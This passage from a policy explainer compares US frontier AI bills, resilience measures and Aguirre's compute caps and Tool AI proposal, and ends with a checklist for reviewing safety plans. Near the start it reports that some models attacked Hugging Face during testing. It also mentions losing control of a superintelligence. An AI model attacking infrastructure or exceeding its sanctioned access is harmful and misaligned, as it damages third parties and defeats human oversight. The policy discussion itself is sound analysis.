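| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The bills require checks at different times. Requiring a licence only at release assumes that a model does no harm before then, but some models attacked Hugging Face during tests. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, set limits on the growth of capabilities. In the invented example, if all three dangers took twice as long to arrive, the reversed order would leave a gap of six months instead of 12, the same improvement as sharing half the work.

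The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, as long as the whole schedule in the example. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Rules for developers work best when a few large companies build all the dangerous models. They miss a small company that builds a dangerous specialised model, or that matches last year's leaders with cheaper methods. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where development ends and deployment begins, which matters when one company trains a model and another turns it into an agent.

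Enforcement also requires staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, warns that a required evaluation is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. OpenAI's proposal relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The institute thought government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. In an endorsement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues instead that a competitive market of verifiers will work and that freezing perfect rules in place won't, because the technology changes too fast. His point about speed is good, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may have a reason to be lenient unless somebody holds them responsible for what they miss.

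A growing queue of untested models would show that the regulator can't keep up. A serious incident involving a developer below the size limit would show that the limit is in the wrong place.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden them, leaving little other protection if Congress had prepared for the wrong danger. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), while Congress has passed none of its bills.

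### Making society better at absorbing errors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on predicting what models will do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage and recover. They ask policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They divide such measures into four groups:

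- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts into government;
- direct defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- promoting competition and open models, which would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

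They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The last group depends on what kind of AI arrives, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible with open models, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

Biology offers the clearest example of resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, special equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which helps whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a specialised biology program or a textbook. In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already use.

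They also argue that society has already absorbed machines that are far better than people at finding flaws in software. Automated testing tools have been free for years, and defenders made good use of them. They admit that earlier changes were not smooth, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. The comparison is weaker now than when they made it in May 2026, before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

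Resilience needs many organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete action by the US federal government, even on measures supported by people who otherwise disagree about AI, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They think politicians prefer to restrict AI companies because that requires fewer people to cooperate. *Radical Optionality*, an essay with a similar starting point, argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios, since nobody knows which abilities and risks will emerge.

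The plan's greatest limitation is that people can recover only from harm they survive. Resilience helps when a hospital's computers fail for a week, but it would do little if people lost control of a superintelligence. For ordinary harms, a drafter can check whether the plan is working by measuring how long hospitals take to fix a known flaw, or what share of DNA orders companies screen. If these figures don't improve while models do, the country is becoming less resilient.

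### Imposing the order by law

Older roadmaps predicted that useful specialised tools would come well before AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would make a similar order compulsory. Aguirre defines full AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these, such as a self-driving car or a general model that answers questions but doesn't act. AGI would have to wait until people had the science and institutions to control it.

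He proposes several legal measures:

1. Companies would report the computation behind large models.
2. Governments would cap it, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. By his figures, the second limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do.
3. The makers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. A company could escape this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.
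4. The most capable systems would need a licence before development, based on evidence of safety.

Governments could enforce the caps through the chips. A chip could be made to stop working unless its digital permit is regularly renewed. Only a few companies make the hardware, so Aguirre thinks inspectors would not need to search every office.

If this worked, defenders would get powerful tools first, and safety teams would no longer have to guess when AGI was coming. But it would require at least the United States and China to agree, and people would have to wait for, or go without, whatever only AGI could provide. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a plan with a single chokepoint can fail all at once if someone finds a cheaper way to train models. They estimate that such restrictions delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most, but concede that even this delay can be valuable if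 defenders use it. In the example, keeping C from attackers for three months would close the last gap in the table.

Aguirre concedes that better methods would make the caps less effective, as they already do with today's compute thresholds. If methods improved at the rate found in an image recognition study he cites, governments would have to lower the cap to about a sixteenth of its original level over three years to keep blocking the same ability.

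Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence separate may be even harder. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that developers may struggle to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous. If customers routinely turn permitted tools into autonomous agents, or if models under the cap match those it was meant to prevent, the law no longer controls which kinds of systems come first.

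Congress has shown little sign that it will try the full version soon. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but that no AI bill had a timetable for a vote. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth are a narrower version of the same idea. Hashim and colleagues think these limits would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

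A drafter can combine most of these choices. The easiest ones to start with are shared safeguards and independent triggers, which help whether narrow or general systems come first. The main conflict is between releasing powerful models openly and trying to bar AGI, because anyone can modify an open model in private.

### A one-page checklist

The right-hand column gives the answers that should send a plan back to its authors.

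| Question for the reviewer | Revise the plan if |
|---|---|
| Which events must come in a particular order for the plan to work? | Nobody has written the order down |
| What changes under the reversal test? | A measure loses its coverage, timing, information or owner |
| Can each trigger work alone? | One has to wait for another |
| Who responds to a danger that nobody listed, and how soon? | There is no name or no deadline |
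| What happens when tests can't rule out a danger? | Work continues until somebody has proof |
| Which safeguards protect against several dangers? | Staff will build them last |
| What protection remains if a shared safeguard fails? | None |
| How long would each danger go uncovered if it came first? | Longer than the developer is willing to pause |
| Do the rules reach small developers, internal use and testing? | They begin only at release, or only above a certain size |
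| How much could models improve between reviews? | More than the safeguards can handle |
| Which outsiders can examine the evidence? | None, or only people the developer chooses |
| Who is paying for each measure and carrying it out? | The measure exists only on paper |
| What would show that a measure is failing? | Nobody is checking for it |
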